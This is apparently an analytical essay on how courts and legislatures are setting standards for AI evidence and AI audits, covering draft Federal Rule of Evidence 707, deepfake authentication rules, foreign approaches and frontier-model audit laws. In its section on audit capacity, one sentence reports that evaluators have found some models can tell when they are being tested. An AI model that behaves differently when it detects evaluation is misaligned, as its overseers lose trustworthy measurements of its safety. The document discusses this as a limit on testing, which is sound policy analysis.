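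The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules drafted a separate Rule 707 to close this gap rather than amend Rule 702, which covers every kind of expert and which the committee had just changed in 2023. Under the draft, machine output offered without an expert has to meet Rule 702's requirements if that rule would apply to the same conclusion from a human witness.

### Two versions of Rule 707

The committee published its first draft in August 2025 and rewrote much of it in May 2026.

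| | Draft of August 2025 | Redraft of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence covered | "Machine-generated" evidence | Evidence that is a product of "artificial intelligence" |
| Standard | A cross-reference to Rule 702 | The same four requirements, written out |
| Need for an expert | None in the text | An expert ordinarily has to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence |
| Notice to the other side | Discussed only in the accompanying note | A condition of admissibility |
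| Exemption | Simple scientific instruments | Facts a judge may accept without proof, such as distances on Google Maps |
| Definition of AI | None | Taken from a federal statute of 2020 |

Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad because it might cover emails, faxes and plain copies of a phone's contents. The new term also has problems. The statute defines AI as a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" towards goals that people set. The Justice Department, which uses a different definition, pointed out that many tools combine AI with other software. A judge would have to work out which part of such a tool produced the evidence.

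The most important change concerns experts. The committee's reporter, law professor Daniel Capra, offered three versions. The first always required an expert to establish reliability, and the third also required one at trial, where the other side could cross-examine. Committee members preferred the second, under which the judge may accept other proof in "exceptional circumstances", such as convincing validation tests.

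That compromise makes sense. A validation study is more direct evidence of how often a system errs than an expert's account of how it works. Running a program on thousands of samples with known answers also costs far less than putting human examiners through the same test. But somebody still has to judge whether the test resembled the case at hand. A face-matching program that does well on passport photographs may do badly on a blurred image from a shop camera.

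The draft note that accompanies the rule lists what a judge should usually consider:

- whether the training data represent the population involved in the case
- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances
- what records the system keeps, and whether someone else could reproduce or audit the result
- whether people independent of the developer have evaluated the system, and whether they and the opposing party can get access to it
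- whether the opposing party has learned enough about how the system works

The fourth item goes further than the *Daubert* factors, which include peer review but not whether outsiders can obtain the method. Access matters more for AI because a developer can refuse to license a program to critics, while anyone can try a fingerprint examiner's method.

The note also says that when nobody can explain a system, a judge should usually find that its reliability has not been shown. An expert can overcome this by describing how the developers trained the system and citing studies that show it has a low error rate. Without that exception, the rule would exclude much of modern machine learning, including systems that make fewer mistakes than people do.

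Even reliable output may affect a jury differently from a human expert's opinion. According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025), the committee tentatively agreed after its November 2025 meeting to endorse a jury instruction like the one judges may give about experts. Under the 2026 note, the judge should consider telling jurors that machine evidence can be wrong and that they should not assume it is reliable just because a machine produced it.

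### Who wanted the rule

The committee received 59 written comments by the deadline. Three supported the rule as it stood, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. In its May agenda, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) counted more than 70 comments, presumably including late ones.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the New York City Bar Association said that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Nicole Owens, the federal public defender in Idaho, told the committee the same in May. She accepted that a straight copy of a phone's contents may need no expert, but said that when police use an AI tool to infer from that copy who is working with whom, the tool is doing an analyst's job. Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor who helped develop the rule, added that a judge can now admit such a conclusion through an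 ordinary witness without any Rule 702 scrutiny.

The Justice Department said it would prefer to have no Rule 707. Its representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, said AI evidence presented without an expert had not yet become a problem in court. She also argued that judges can already require an expert under Rule 611, which gives them control over how parties present evidence. Rule 611 allows judges to do this but does not require it. The committee amended Rule 702 in 2023 because judges were too often leaving reliability to the jury, even though that rule already required them to check it.

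The department and the defenders also disagreed about how often this evidence already appears. The defenders are better placed to notice it because they represent the people it is used against, though they also have a reason to stress it. A count of recent federal prosecutions that used AI output without an expert would settle much of this disagreement, but the Federal Judicial Center surveyed judges about deepfakes instead.

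Business groups supported proposed Rule 707 less than they had supported reform of Rule 702. The Washington Legal Foundation, which had urged the Supreme Court to take up *Sommerville*, asked the committee to reject the new rule. In WLF's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026), it called the aim laudable but argued that the text would let in more unreliable testimony. Several commenters similarly worried that a rule for AI evidence offered without an expert would encourage parties to drop their experts. The redraft largely answers this objection by ordinarily requiring an expert.

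Lawyers for Civil Justice, the defence group that had campaigned for the 2023 amendment, did not press for quick adoption either. Its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* asked whether the rules are necessary and whether anyone can properly test AI evidence at trial without an expert to cross-examine. It also called for rules that stay workable for companies. Companies use AI throughout their business and may want to offer its output as evidence themselves, so they have less to gain from a strict test than they did when the experts being tested were mostly the plaintiffs'.

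Others objected to the design. One submission in the hearing papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) argued that the committee could write standards for machines directly, so that readers would not have to translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" into terms that fit algorithms. Capra replied that separate standards would subject an expert who relied on AI to one set of rules and the AI output to another. His answer is convincing for the standard itself, and the draft note already supplies most of the machine-specific detail that the critics wanted.

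Criminal defendants are the people most likely to benefit from Rule 707, and its most determined opponent is the government department that prosecutes them, which has a seat on the committee. The English bill would also have helped mainly defendants, and it failed even though prosecutors supported it.

### Why the committee waited

The committee began studying AI in 2023 and held two symposia. It published Rule 707 without presuming that the rule would go forward, and hoped the comments would show whether anyone needed it. The comment period ran from 15 August 2025 to 16 February 2026, with hearings on 15 and 29 January, according to Congress.wiki's *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025).

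At the meeting on 7 May, everyone agreed that the changes were large enough to require a second round of public comment. Members could have started it that summer, but they voted unanimously to study the redraft further because they wanted technical advice on how to define AI and how a party might prove that AI output is reliable. Judge James Dever, who chairs the Standing Committee, supported the delay and called deliberation "a feature and not a bug" of rulemaking. But *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results* (Overley, 2026) described the decision as an agreement to "dramatically delay action".

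The committee arranged to hear from technical experts and trial lawyers in Boston on 15 October. Lexvisio (2026) summarised the criticisms the committee would have to address, which were that the first draft was too broad, came too early and would cause too much litigation over side issues. The session does not seem to have resolved them. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that the project is held up by concerns about burdens on lawyers and the definition of AI, and that officials are "inching toward mothballing" it. This is a reporter's impression, not a formal decision. The Standing Committee, which would have to approve any new publication, next meets on 5 January 2027.

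Waiting can delay a rule by more than the months between meetings. A rule published in the summer of 2026 could have taken effect in December 2028 at the earliest, and a year's delay moves that to December 2029. Shapiro argued for waiting because AI may be in an unforeseeable place within two years. That is also a reason to start, because a committee that waits for the technology to settle may never publish anything. The redraft would hold up fairly well as AI changes because its four requirements do not depend on how a system works.

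This history qualifies the earlier finding that a test is easier to adopt when no legislature has to vote on it. When the judges' committees amended Rule 702 in 2000 and 2023, they had a Supreme Court precedent to build on and the support of business groups. Rule 707 follows the same procedure but lacks that organised support.

### Deepfakes and Rule 901(c)

The committee's second draft deals with deepfakes, which are images, audio or video that AI has fabricated to look or sound real. When a party openly presents evidence as AI output, the court has to ask whether the method works, but with a suspected deepfake it has to ask whether the item is authentic, meaning that it is what the party offering it claims. The current standard for authenticity is low, and the jury will normally see a video if a witness says that he recognises the people in it.

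The UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)* notes that the committee considered a draft Rule 901(c) in November 2024. The May 2026 version has two steps. The party challenging an item must first produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI fabricated it. The party offering the item must then convince the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. This makes the judge a gatekeeper, as Rule 702 does for experts, and a witness who recognises the faces would no longer be enough to authenticate the item.

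Capra described two cases that would have come out differently under the draft. In Virginia, a federal court accepted a witness's testimony as proof that a video was authentic despite a credible challenge. In New York, an appeal court excluded a video, and a dissenting judge complained that the majority was making parties prove in every case that their recordings were not deepfakes. The draft would have helped the challenger in Virginia and the party offering the video in New York.

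The first step may be too hard or too easy to meet. Shapiro asked how anyone could show that an undetectable fake is a fake. Capra suggested indirect signs, such as the device the file came from. Furman worried instead that a defendant might shift the burden simply by swearing that he is not the person in the video. If judges accept such statements, prosecutors may have to authenticate many genuine recordings to the higher standard, but if they don't, careful forgeries will usually avoid that standard.

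The Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, asked all federal trial judges whether they had faced a deepfake challenge. About 45% replied, and 15 of those 931 judges (1.6%) had faced one. Of the others, 82% said they would want some initial evidence, which the draft would require, before looking into such a claim, and a narrow majority wanted the rules amended.

The survey is good evidence that few parties in federal courts are alleging deepfakes, but it cannot show how many deepfakes go unnoticed. A judge described one case in which a defendant pleaded guilty to obstructing justice after fabricated audiovisual evidence had led to another person's indictment. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI* (2026), OpenAI and Meta, which build the technology, warned in October that deepfakes could challenge American courts.

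Some committee members saw nothing new in the problem, since judges have long dealt with forgeries and offering a fake is a crime. Furman answered that AI fakes are easy to make and hard to detect, and that jurors find it very hard to disregard a recording of a defendant doing something. The committee decided to keep the draft ready in case it is needed. But this saves only the drafting time, since publication, comments and approval would still take more than two years. In Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*, the law professor Rebecca Delfino, who had proposed that judges instead of juries decide whether evidence is authentic, warned in 2024 that judges would get no new tools for at least three to five years, which fits the current timetable.

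English ministers also wanted a reliable count of unreliable experts before they would act. Undetected deepfakes are just as hard to count, so the problem would have to become serious before it appeared in the numbers.

### Louisiana and California

American states can move faster. A 2025 Louisiana statute requires lawyers to use reasonable diligence to check that evidence is authentic before they offer it. Lawyers break the rule if they offer evidence that they knew or should have known was false or artificially manipulated, and don't disclose it. The statute costs the courts nothing and gives lawyers a reason to question their own clients. But it contains no reliability test, so a lawyer could comply while offering genuine output from an untested program.

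In 2025, California's legislature passed a bill directing the Judicial Council, which makes rules for the state's courts, to review AI evidence and write any rules needed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, which also required warnings on some AI products. California's judges have meanwhile relied on their existing powers. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a trial court threw out a lawsuit in 2025 after concluding that the plaintiffs had submitted fabricated videos. Mach (2026), in *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada’s rules*, reports that the court became suspicious because the people in the videos spoke and moved their faces with little expression, a flaw that better fakes will not have.

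### Canada: judges move first again

On 20 October 2026 the Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees the country's federally appointed judges, released non-binding guidance on digital evidence (Mach, 2026, *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*). The guidance sets out how existing law applies to three kinds of material, according to the defence lawyer Kyla Lee in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (2026).

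If a party openly presents AI output, the guidance tells judges to assess it as they would expert evidence. They should ask whether people in the field accept the tool, whether anyone can explain and test the method, what its error rate is and whether a human supervised it. These questions are close to the factors from *J.-L.J.*, and they apply whether or not an expert testifies. Canada's guidance therefore addresses much of what Rule 707 would, but it is only advisory. For material that a party passes off as genuine, the main question is authenticity. For documents that a person wrote with AI's help, the question is whether that person can explain and stand behind each statement.

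The guidance also warns judges not to rely on their own eyes or on commercial detection software to decide whether a recording is real. Detectors help with screening, but a party who relies on one should explain its method and error rate through an expert. A judge also should not accept that a recording is fake merely because deepfakes exist. In *R. v. Medow* (2025), an Ontario court rejected unsupported claims that police had manipulated body-camera footage.

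Canadian statutes are less cautious. The Canada Evidence Act, amended in 2000 to deal with electronic records, presumes that a record is sound if the system storing it was working properly. Kelly Friedman, a litigator whom Mach interviewed, says that many deepfakes could easily meet this standard. The presumption made sense when the main danger was a faulty computer, but a working phone will store a fabricated video just as accurately as a real one.

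Ontario may soon have binding rules. Wilbur (2026) reports in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* that the province's Civil Rules Committee has sent a draft to the attorney general, with revised text expected in November. Under the draft, if a party acknowledges using AI, the court could require the party to identify the system, its training data and its inputs, and to provide evidence that the result is valid and reliable. If the court finds that material is undisclosed AI output, it would presume the material inadmissible.

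The Ontario draft also covers prompts, the instructions a user gives the AI. The American redraft does not mention them. Justice Peter Lauwers, who chairs the committee, gave the example of asking an AI to compare a worker's productivity with that of colleagues, or asking it to compare the worker's lack of productivity. The second question invites a worse answer. Prompts may reveal a lawyer's strategy, so the draft would not force anyone to disclose them, but a judge could refuse the evidence if a party keeps them secret. This is a clever solution because it protects the lawyer's confidences and makes the side that wants to use the output bear the consequences of secrecy.

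### England's presumption that computers work

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. A statute used to require prosecutors to show that a computer was working properly before a court could admit its records. Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999, following a 1997 recommendation by the Law Commission, which later proposed the reliability test for experts.

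The Post Office scandal showed how the presumption can harm defendants. Horizon, the accounting software in Post Office branches, reported shortfalls that did not exist, and more than 900 people who ran or worked in branches were prosecuted based on its figures. A defendant who blamed the software had to find evidence of a fault, but the records that might have shown one belonged to the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu. The High Court found in 2019 that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing convictions.

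In January 2025, more than five years after the High Court's finding, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption. Ministers and Parliament had dealt with the victims before turning to the rule of evidence, much as other governments responded to scandals over experts by reforming institutions.

Rule 707 as redrafted would probably not cover bookkeeping software like Horizon, because recording transactions and adding them up hardly counts as making "predictions, recommendations or decisions". Limiting the rule to AI spares courts many pointless hearings, but it assumes that ordinary software is safe enough to leave to the older rules.

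English practice is moving towards disclosure by experts who use AI. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) links a judge's instruction to a recommendation by the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure. The 2014 rules for experts took the same approach, requiring disclosure without obliging judges to exclude evidence.

### Australia and India

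Australia's uniform Evidence Acts also contain a presumption about machines. If a device or process ordinarily produces a certain result when used properly, the court presumes that it did so on the occasion in question, unless there is evidence to raise a doubt. This presumption suits machines that either work or break down, but not a face-matching program, which can return ten innocent people while working exactly as designed. The Acts' section on experts requires a person with specialised knowledge, so, like Rule 702, it fits a program poorly.

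Australian courts have acted mainly through practice notes, which are directions on procedure. Since February 2025, the Supreme Court of New South Wales has required experts to get its permission before using generative AI to draft or prepare the content of a report. In 2005, law reformers likewise preferred court rules to a new test for experts. The Victorian Law Reform Commission began a review of AI in the state's courts and tribunals in 2024.

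India has the most formal rule of the five. Section 63 of the 2023 evidence statute makes an electronic record admissible if a certificate accompanies it. The Supreme Court had already held in 2020 that the older statute's certificate was mandatory. The new certificate needs two signatures, one from the person in charge of the device and one from an expert. It also records the file's hash value, a short code calculated from the file's contents that will almost certainly change if someone later alters the file.

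These checks deal well with tampering after the police or a party has copied a file, which is what the parliamentary committee had worried about. They do not show whether an AI program's conclusion is correct or whether the original file was real. The certificate for a deepfake could be accurate in every detail, including the hash value, even though the video shows something that never happened.

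## How fast and how unevenly will verification standards for AI spread?

A court examines an AI system only when someone offers its output as evidence. Verification standards for AI, which require checks on a developer's claims about its system, apply earlier and cover systems that may never come up in a lawsuit. Governments have written many such standards since 2021, but by December 2026 most of those that require an outside checker had not begun to apply.

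### What is in force

The European Union's AI Act, published in July 2024, has the most detailed rules. Before selling a high-risk system, such as software for screening job applicants, a company must carry out a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy and human oversight. An approved outside body does this for products that already needed outside checks, including many medical devices. For most other high-risk uses, including police lie detectors, which are modern versions of the machine in *Frye*, the company assesses its own system.

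These duties do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. This law moved most of the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027, and the rules for AI inside regulated products to August 2028. The rules for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025. Developers of these models can follow a Code of Practice, which asks makers of the most capable models to use outside evaluators, with exceptions.

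In the United States, the states have moved first. California's law on frontier models (the most advanced ones) took effect in January 2026 and was the first to require standardised safety disclosures from their developers, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York's version takes effect in January 2027. Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that, from 2028, requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Advocates had wanted the same duty in California and New York, but it was dropped from both laws, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

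Congress has passed nothing comparable. The main proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which House members introduced in July 2026. Its provisions include independent audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). In October, Politico published a rival draft that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had been circulating to lawmakers.

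Two voluntary kinds of checking, certification and outside testing, fill some of the gap. Auditors can certify that a company meets ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for how organisations should manage their AI, for example by assigning responsibility and reviewing risks. The certificate does not measure how often any system makes mistakes. Government institutes in Britain and the United States, and independent evaluators such as METR, test some frontier models by agreement with the developer, who decides how much access they get.

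| Standard | Who checks | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Mostly the company itself, an approved body for some products | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | The developer, with some outside evaluators | In force since August 2025 |
| California frontier law | The developer | In force since January 2026 |
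| New York frontier law | The developer | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois frontier law | An independent auditor | Takes effect January 2027, audits from 2028 |
| California auditor registry | Registered auditors | Due by January 2029 |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent auditors | Before the House |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Evaluators who certify themselves | Not introduced, under revision |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A certification body | Voluntary |
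| Testing by institutes and evaluators | The institute or evaluator | Voluntary |

Some plans have been dropped. In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed a broader California bill that would have required yearly audits. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive that would have helped injured people obtain evidence about high-risk systems from the companies behind them.

### Who wants the checks

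When legislatures adopted a reliability test for expert evidence, business groups were usually pressing for it. Checks on AI would most benefit the people whom a system might harm later. Like the defendants who stood to gain from England's 2011 bill, these people don't yet know who they are, so they have no organisation to press for them.

Banks and hospitals that buy AI tools have a reason to ask for verification, because they want something to show their own regulators. Auditors also want the work. Developers are divided. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported the two auditing laws that Newsom signed in September, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because they would add Californian rules to standards still being written elsewhere.

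Large developers also gain if one federal rule replaces several state ones, and the bills in Congress offer them this exchange. A bipartisan draft in June would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would replace the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. If Congress enacts an audit duty, it will probably do so in a bill that also overrides state law. A floor vote in either chamber on an audit bill without such a clause would count against this prediction. If a second state adopted an audit duty, the federal exchange would become more attractive to developers.

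Party may matter here as it seems to with the evidence rules, but in the opposite direction. All three states with frontier laws voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, while the nine that had adopted the 2023 wording of Rule 702 voted for Donald Trump. Three states picked at random would all be Harris states about 5% of the time, so this is weaker evidence than the pattern for Rule 702. Federal policy also fits the partisan divide. In December 2025 Trump ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome" national standard (Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*). Until Congress acts, the next frontier laws will probably come from Democratic states. A frontier law in a state that voted for Trump would suggest that support no longer divides by party.

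### Who pays the checker

English ministers rejected a reliability test because the courts would have had to pay for the hearings. Legislators writing AI rules have mostly avoided that problem by charging the developers. The bill the Illinois General Assembly passed requires each large developer to pay its own auditor and a share of the state's costs of administering the law. Cost to the public should therefore rarely stop a legislature from adopting a verification standard.

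The difficulty comes later, because the developer both chooses and pays the auditor. Courts know this problem well from expert witnesses. The Illinois law forbids developers and auditors to have a financial interest in each other and bars payment that depends on the audit's result. But a developer who dislikes a report can still hire a different auditor the next year.

Anthropic's draft bill has the same rule on payment but sets fewer conditions on who may evaluate models. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check developers' models. They would need no licence and could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock,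 who expects auditors to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would set standards for evaluators. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the part on state laws, and its head of federal affairs suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

Bullock's worry has experimental support from another field. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire the auditors who measured their pollution, and many auditors reported readings just under the legal limit. For a random group of factories, Esther Duflo and three other economists assigned the auditors themselves, paid them from a central pool and had some readings checked again. In a 2013 paper, they found that these auditors reported more truthfully and that the factories then polluted less. A smokestack is easier to measure than a language model, so an AI auditor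 under pressure could more easily give a generous report without anyone noticing.

Where developers choose their auditors and nobody checks the auditors' work, audit requirements will probably spread without the audits catching many problems. Illinois's audit reports should help show whether this is happening. The law requires auditors to describe their methodology and the information they reviewed, and developers must publish the reports with redactions, so readers will be able to see whether an auditor ran tests or only read the developer's documents. This will be more informative than the share of reports that find a serious failure, because a low share could mean either that the audits are weak or that developers behave well.

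### Who can act without a legislature

Reliability tests for expert evidence were easier to introduce where judges or a rule committee could create them. Several bodies could likewise create verification standards for AI. Standards organisations write technical standards, the European Commission can issue codes, and a large customer can put a requirement in a contract. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley, reports that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the state's frontier AI law.

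These bodies don't need a vote, but they have still been slow. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's two main standards organisations to produce standards on high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. The first standard, on how providers should manage quality, came out in October 2026, and the others are still in development, according to the European Parliament's note. The Commission has not requested standards for general-purpose models. Rule 707 has stalled in much the same way, so a small expert body seems able to delay a standard as easily as adopt one.

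The European delay matters because a company that follows harmonised standards, which standards bodies write at the Commission's request, is legally presumed to comply. Without them, a company has to work out for itself what the Act's "appropriate level of accuracy" means for its product. Following the Code of Practice for general-purpose models does not give a company this presumption.

Legislators also decide whether another body can later tighten the rules. Anthropic's draft would override state frontier laws and give Commerce no power to set standards, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. Hashim's article calls this rigid, which is a fair criticism when the technology changes so fast. Standards will probably become specific first where an agency has rulemaking power. If federal law does not intervene, New York's office should be among the first American bodies to specify in detail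 what a safety check must contain. If it has proposed nothing by the end of 2027, rulemaking power matters less than assumed here.

### Disclosure instead of checking

England rejected the Law Commission's proposed reliability test and told experts to disclose more instead. California and New York similarly required developers to publish how they manage risk but did not require an auditor. Disclosure costs little and helps outsiders who can read it critically. But developers cannot disclose what they have never measured, just as experts cannot report an error rate that has not been established.

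A separate Illinois bill, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), introduced in February, would give disclosure more legal weight. It would protect developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. In those cases, publication would prevent a lawsuit that might have tested the documents' contents.

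Most governments that act in the next few years will probably require disclosure first, and some will stop there. Of the American states with frontier AI laws, three require disclosure, and one of those, Illinois, also requires audits. Disclosure laws can be a step toward audits, since Illinois copied two of them and added an audit requirement, and two months later California passed a framework for auditors. But a first step can also last for years without leading further. English courts have had guidance instead of a reliability test for twelve years. If neither California nor New York adds an audit requirement by 2029, disclosure has probably become a substitute for audits.

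### Are there enough checkers?

A country's scientific capacity did little to predict whether it adopted a reliability test, but it helped explain whether its courts used the test. The same should hold for AI, where that capacity is short. The Illinois law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but those were written for company accounts, and no equivalent exists for the safety of frontier models. The auditor must also have experience employing experts in frontier model safety, many of whom work or have worked for the developers.

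The first Illinois audits can begin in 2028, which leaves about a year and a half to build the expertise the law needs, according to MultiState's article. California's registry is not due until January 2029, a year later. The state will bar unregistered people from auditing compliance with its law, but StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes a framework for recognising auditors, not for training them.

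People may also think auditors check more than they will. The Illinois audit covers compliance with the law, which mainly requires a developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. An auditor could confirm this without knowing how likely a model is to help someone build a weapon. India's forensic guidelines have the same limit.

Direct tests of a model need more trials than tests of fingerprint examiners. Showing that a model's failure rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. A rate just below that would still mean up to 1,000 failures a day if people use the model a million times a day. The trials also have to resemble real use, but the volunteers in the firearms studies knew they were being tested, and evaluators have found that some models can tell when they are.

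Deadlines will probably slip wherever the method for checking doesn't exist yet. The earliest indicator will come from Europe, where another postponement of the December 2027 date is likely if most of the harmonised standards are still missing that summer. In Illinois, the sign would be a bill to delay the audits.

### Where the comparison with courts fails

Verification standards could spread much faster for AI than reliability tests have for expert evidence. A reliability test for experts has to change the habits of thousands of judges, whereas the frontier AI laws apply to a few companies. Illinois's law covers developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue whose models took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. If these companies comply, the law will take effect for nearly all the models it was written for at the same time.

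AI developers also sell in every state. A Georgia judge who excludes an expert has no effect on a trial in Illinois, but a safety process that a developer builds for one state usually covers the model it offers in all of them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that California, New York and Illinois have in effect set a national standard for this reason. The argument works for disclosure, where the three laws are nearly the same, but is less convincing for audits, which only Illinois requires. Illinois can fine a developer at most $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered, so some firms may decide that a fine costs less than a serious audit.

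Speed is the other large difference. Fingerprint comparison changed little between 1993 and 2023, so a good validation study stays useful for decades. A developer may replace an AI model within months. If a new model comes out every four months, an auditor's annual report will cover three models, two of them already out of date. Computation thresholds also become outdated, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. A model could therefore fall below 10^26 operations without being any safer. A workable standard for AI has to specify a procedure that someone can repeat on every new version. Evidence rules offer little guidance on this beyond the general requirements in the redraft of Rule 707.

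The comparison with courts fits ordinary uses of AI better than frontier models. The EU's high-risk rules will apply to very many companies that sell or use tools for hiring, lending or policing, and each member state has to supervise them. That looks much more like a court system, where many decision-makers of uneven skill judge methods that most of them are seeing for the first time.

Three patterns from the spread of reliability tests in courts have already appeared in AI regulation. Legislators write duties before anyone can check compliance, as the missing European standards show. They also copy one another's text. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says that New York and California now require identical risk frameworks and transparency reports, though whether they will enforce them alike is unknown because New York's law has not taken effect. Finally, those who would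 bear the cost resist. Philip Haynes, a professor of public policy, writes in ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* that the omnibus delayed some duties and eased others for smaller organisations, but widened the bans on harmful uses such as sexual deepfakes made without consent. That combination makes sense if the problem is a shortage of assessors, because a ban needs no conformity assessment.

Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The court would owe no deference to the department or to the independent evaluators. Hashim connects these limits to the company's own treatment by what he calls a capricious executive branch, and a court hearing is a reasonable protection against that. But a judge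 would then have to decide, under time pressure and with few precedents, whether an evaluator's method was sound. Federal judges have had to do the same for expert witnesses since 1993, and in criminal cases they have often failed to do it.

### Does Europe set the world's standard?

The best-known theory of how AI rules will spread predicts that countries will converge on similar ones. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way companies adopt EU rules worldwide when the European market is too big to leave and separate versions of a product cost too much. Foreign governments may then copy the rules, partly because their own exporters already follow them. The European Commission's *AI Act* page makes a similar claim, that the Act "positions Europe to play a leading role globally".

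There is some support for this. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, regulates "high-impact" systems, a category much like the EU's high-risk one. The Illinois liability bill would have copied the EU's safety requirements by reference, accepting a developer's promise to follow them as proof of compliance.

The evidence since 2025 mostly points against European AI rules spreading worldwide. Companies can't follow those rules worldwide until they apply, and the high-risk part of the EU AI Act won't apply before December 2027. The American states that have acted took their text from California. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, describes the Illinois law as part of a push by states for a national framework in the absence of a federal one. Companies can also sometimes afford to offer different AI products in different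 markets. In 2024 Meta held back some of its models from the EU, citing the unpredictable regulatory environment.

Critics of the Act disagree about what its delay means. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act overregulates and that the omnibus only made cosmetic changes and bought Brussels time. On that view, the same conflict will return in 2027. Someone who wants strict rules might also expect this, because the postponement gives companies another year to lobby. The delay alone can't show whether the EU is retreating or waiting for its standards. A second postponement after most of the standards had appeared would be good evidence of retreat.

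For now, Europe's influence is strongest on general-purpose models, where the rules already apply and there are few developers. Bradford's theory should work best under these conditions. If frontier developers start publishing the same outside evaluations in every market because of the Code of Practice, her theory will be right about this part of the Act even if the high-risk rules never spread.

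### What speeds the record allows

A forecast based on a few reforms of evidence law is weak. Two of the five countries, the United States and Canada, adopted a binding test in about thirty years. The five are not a random sample of similar countries, and even if they were, two out of five would be consistent with a true adoption rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%. AI also has features that no evidence reform had, which could raise or lower the rate.

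The times in the record vary just as much, from two years for the American federal test to eighteen in New Jersey. The AI rules so far fall inside this range. The EU proposed its Act in 2021 and will apply the last of the high-risk rules in 2028 at the earliest. The first audits in Illinois will come about four years after California's vetoed audit bill of 2024. Disclosure rules have moved faster. Three states enacted them in about ten months, though nine states had adopted *Daubert* within a year.

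If reform moves quickly, the United States could pass a federal law with licensed evaluators in 2027, the European standards could arrive in time, and outside checks of frontier models could be routine in both places by 2029. If it moves slowly, Congress could replace the state laws with a weak audit requirement, Europe could postpone again, and checks could stay voluntary well into the 2030s. The courts' experience with reliability tests does not rule out either outcome, but it gives more reason to expect uneven progress than any particular speed. Disclosure would be well ahead of checks, and checks of a few frontier developers would be well ahead of checks of everyone else.
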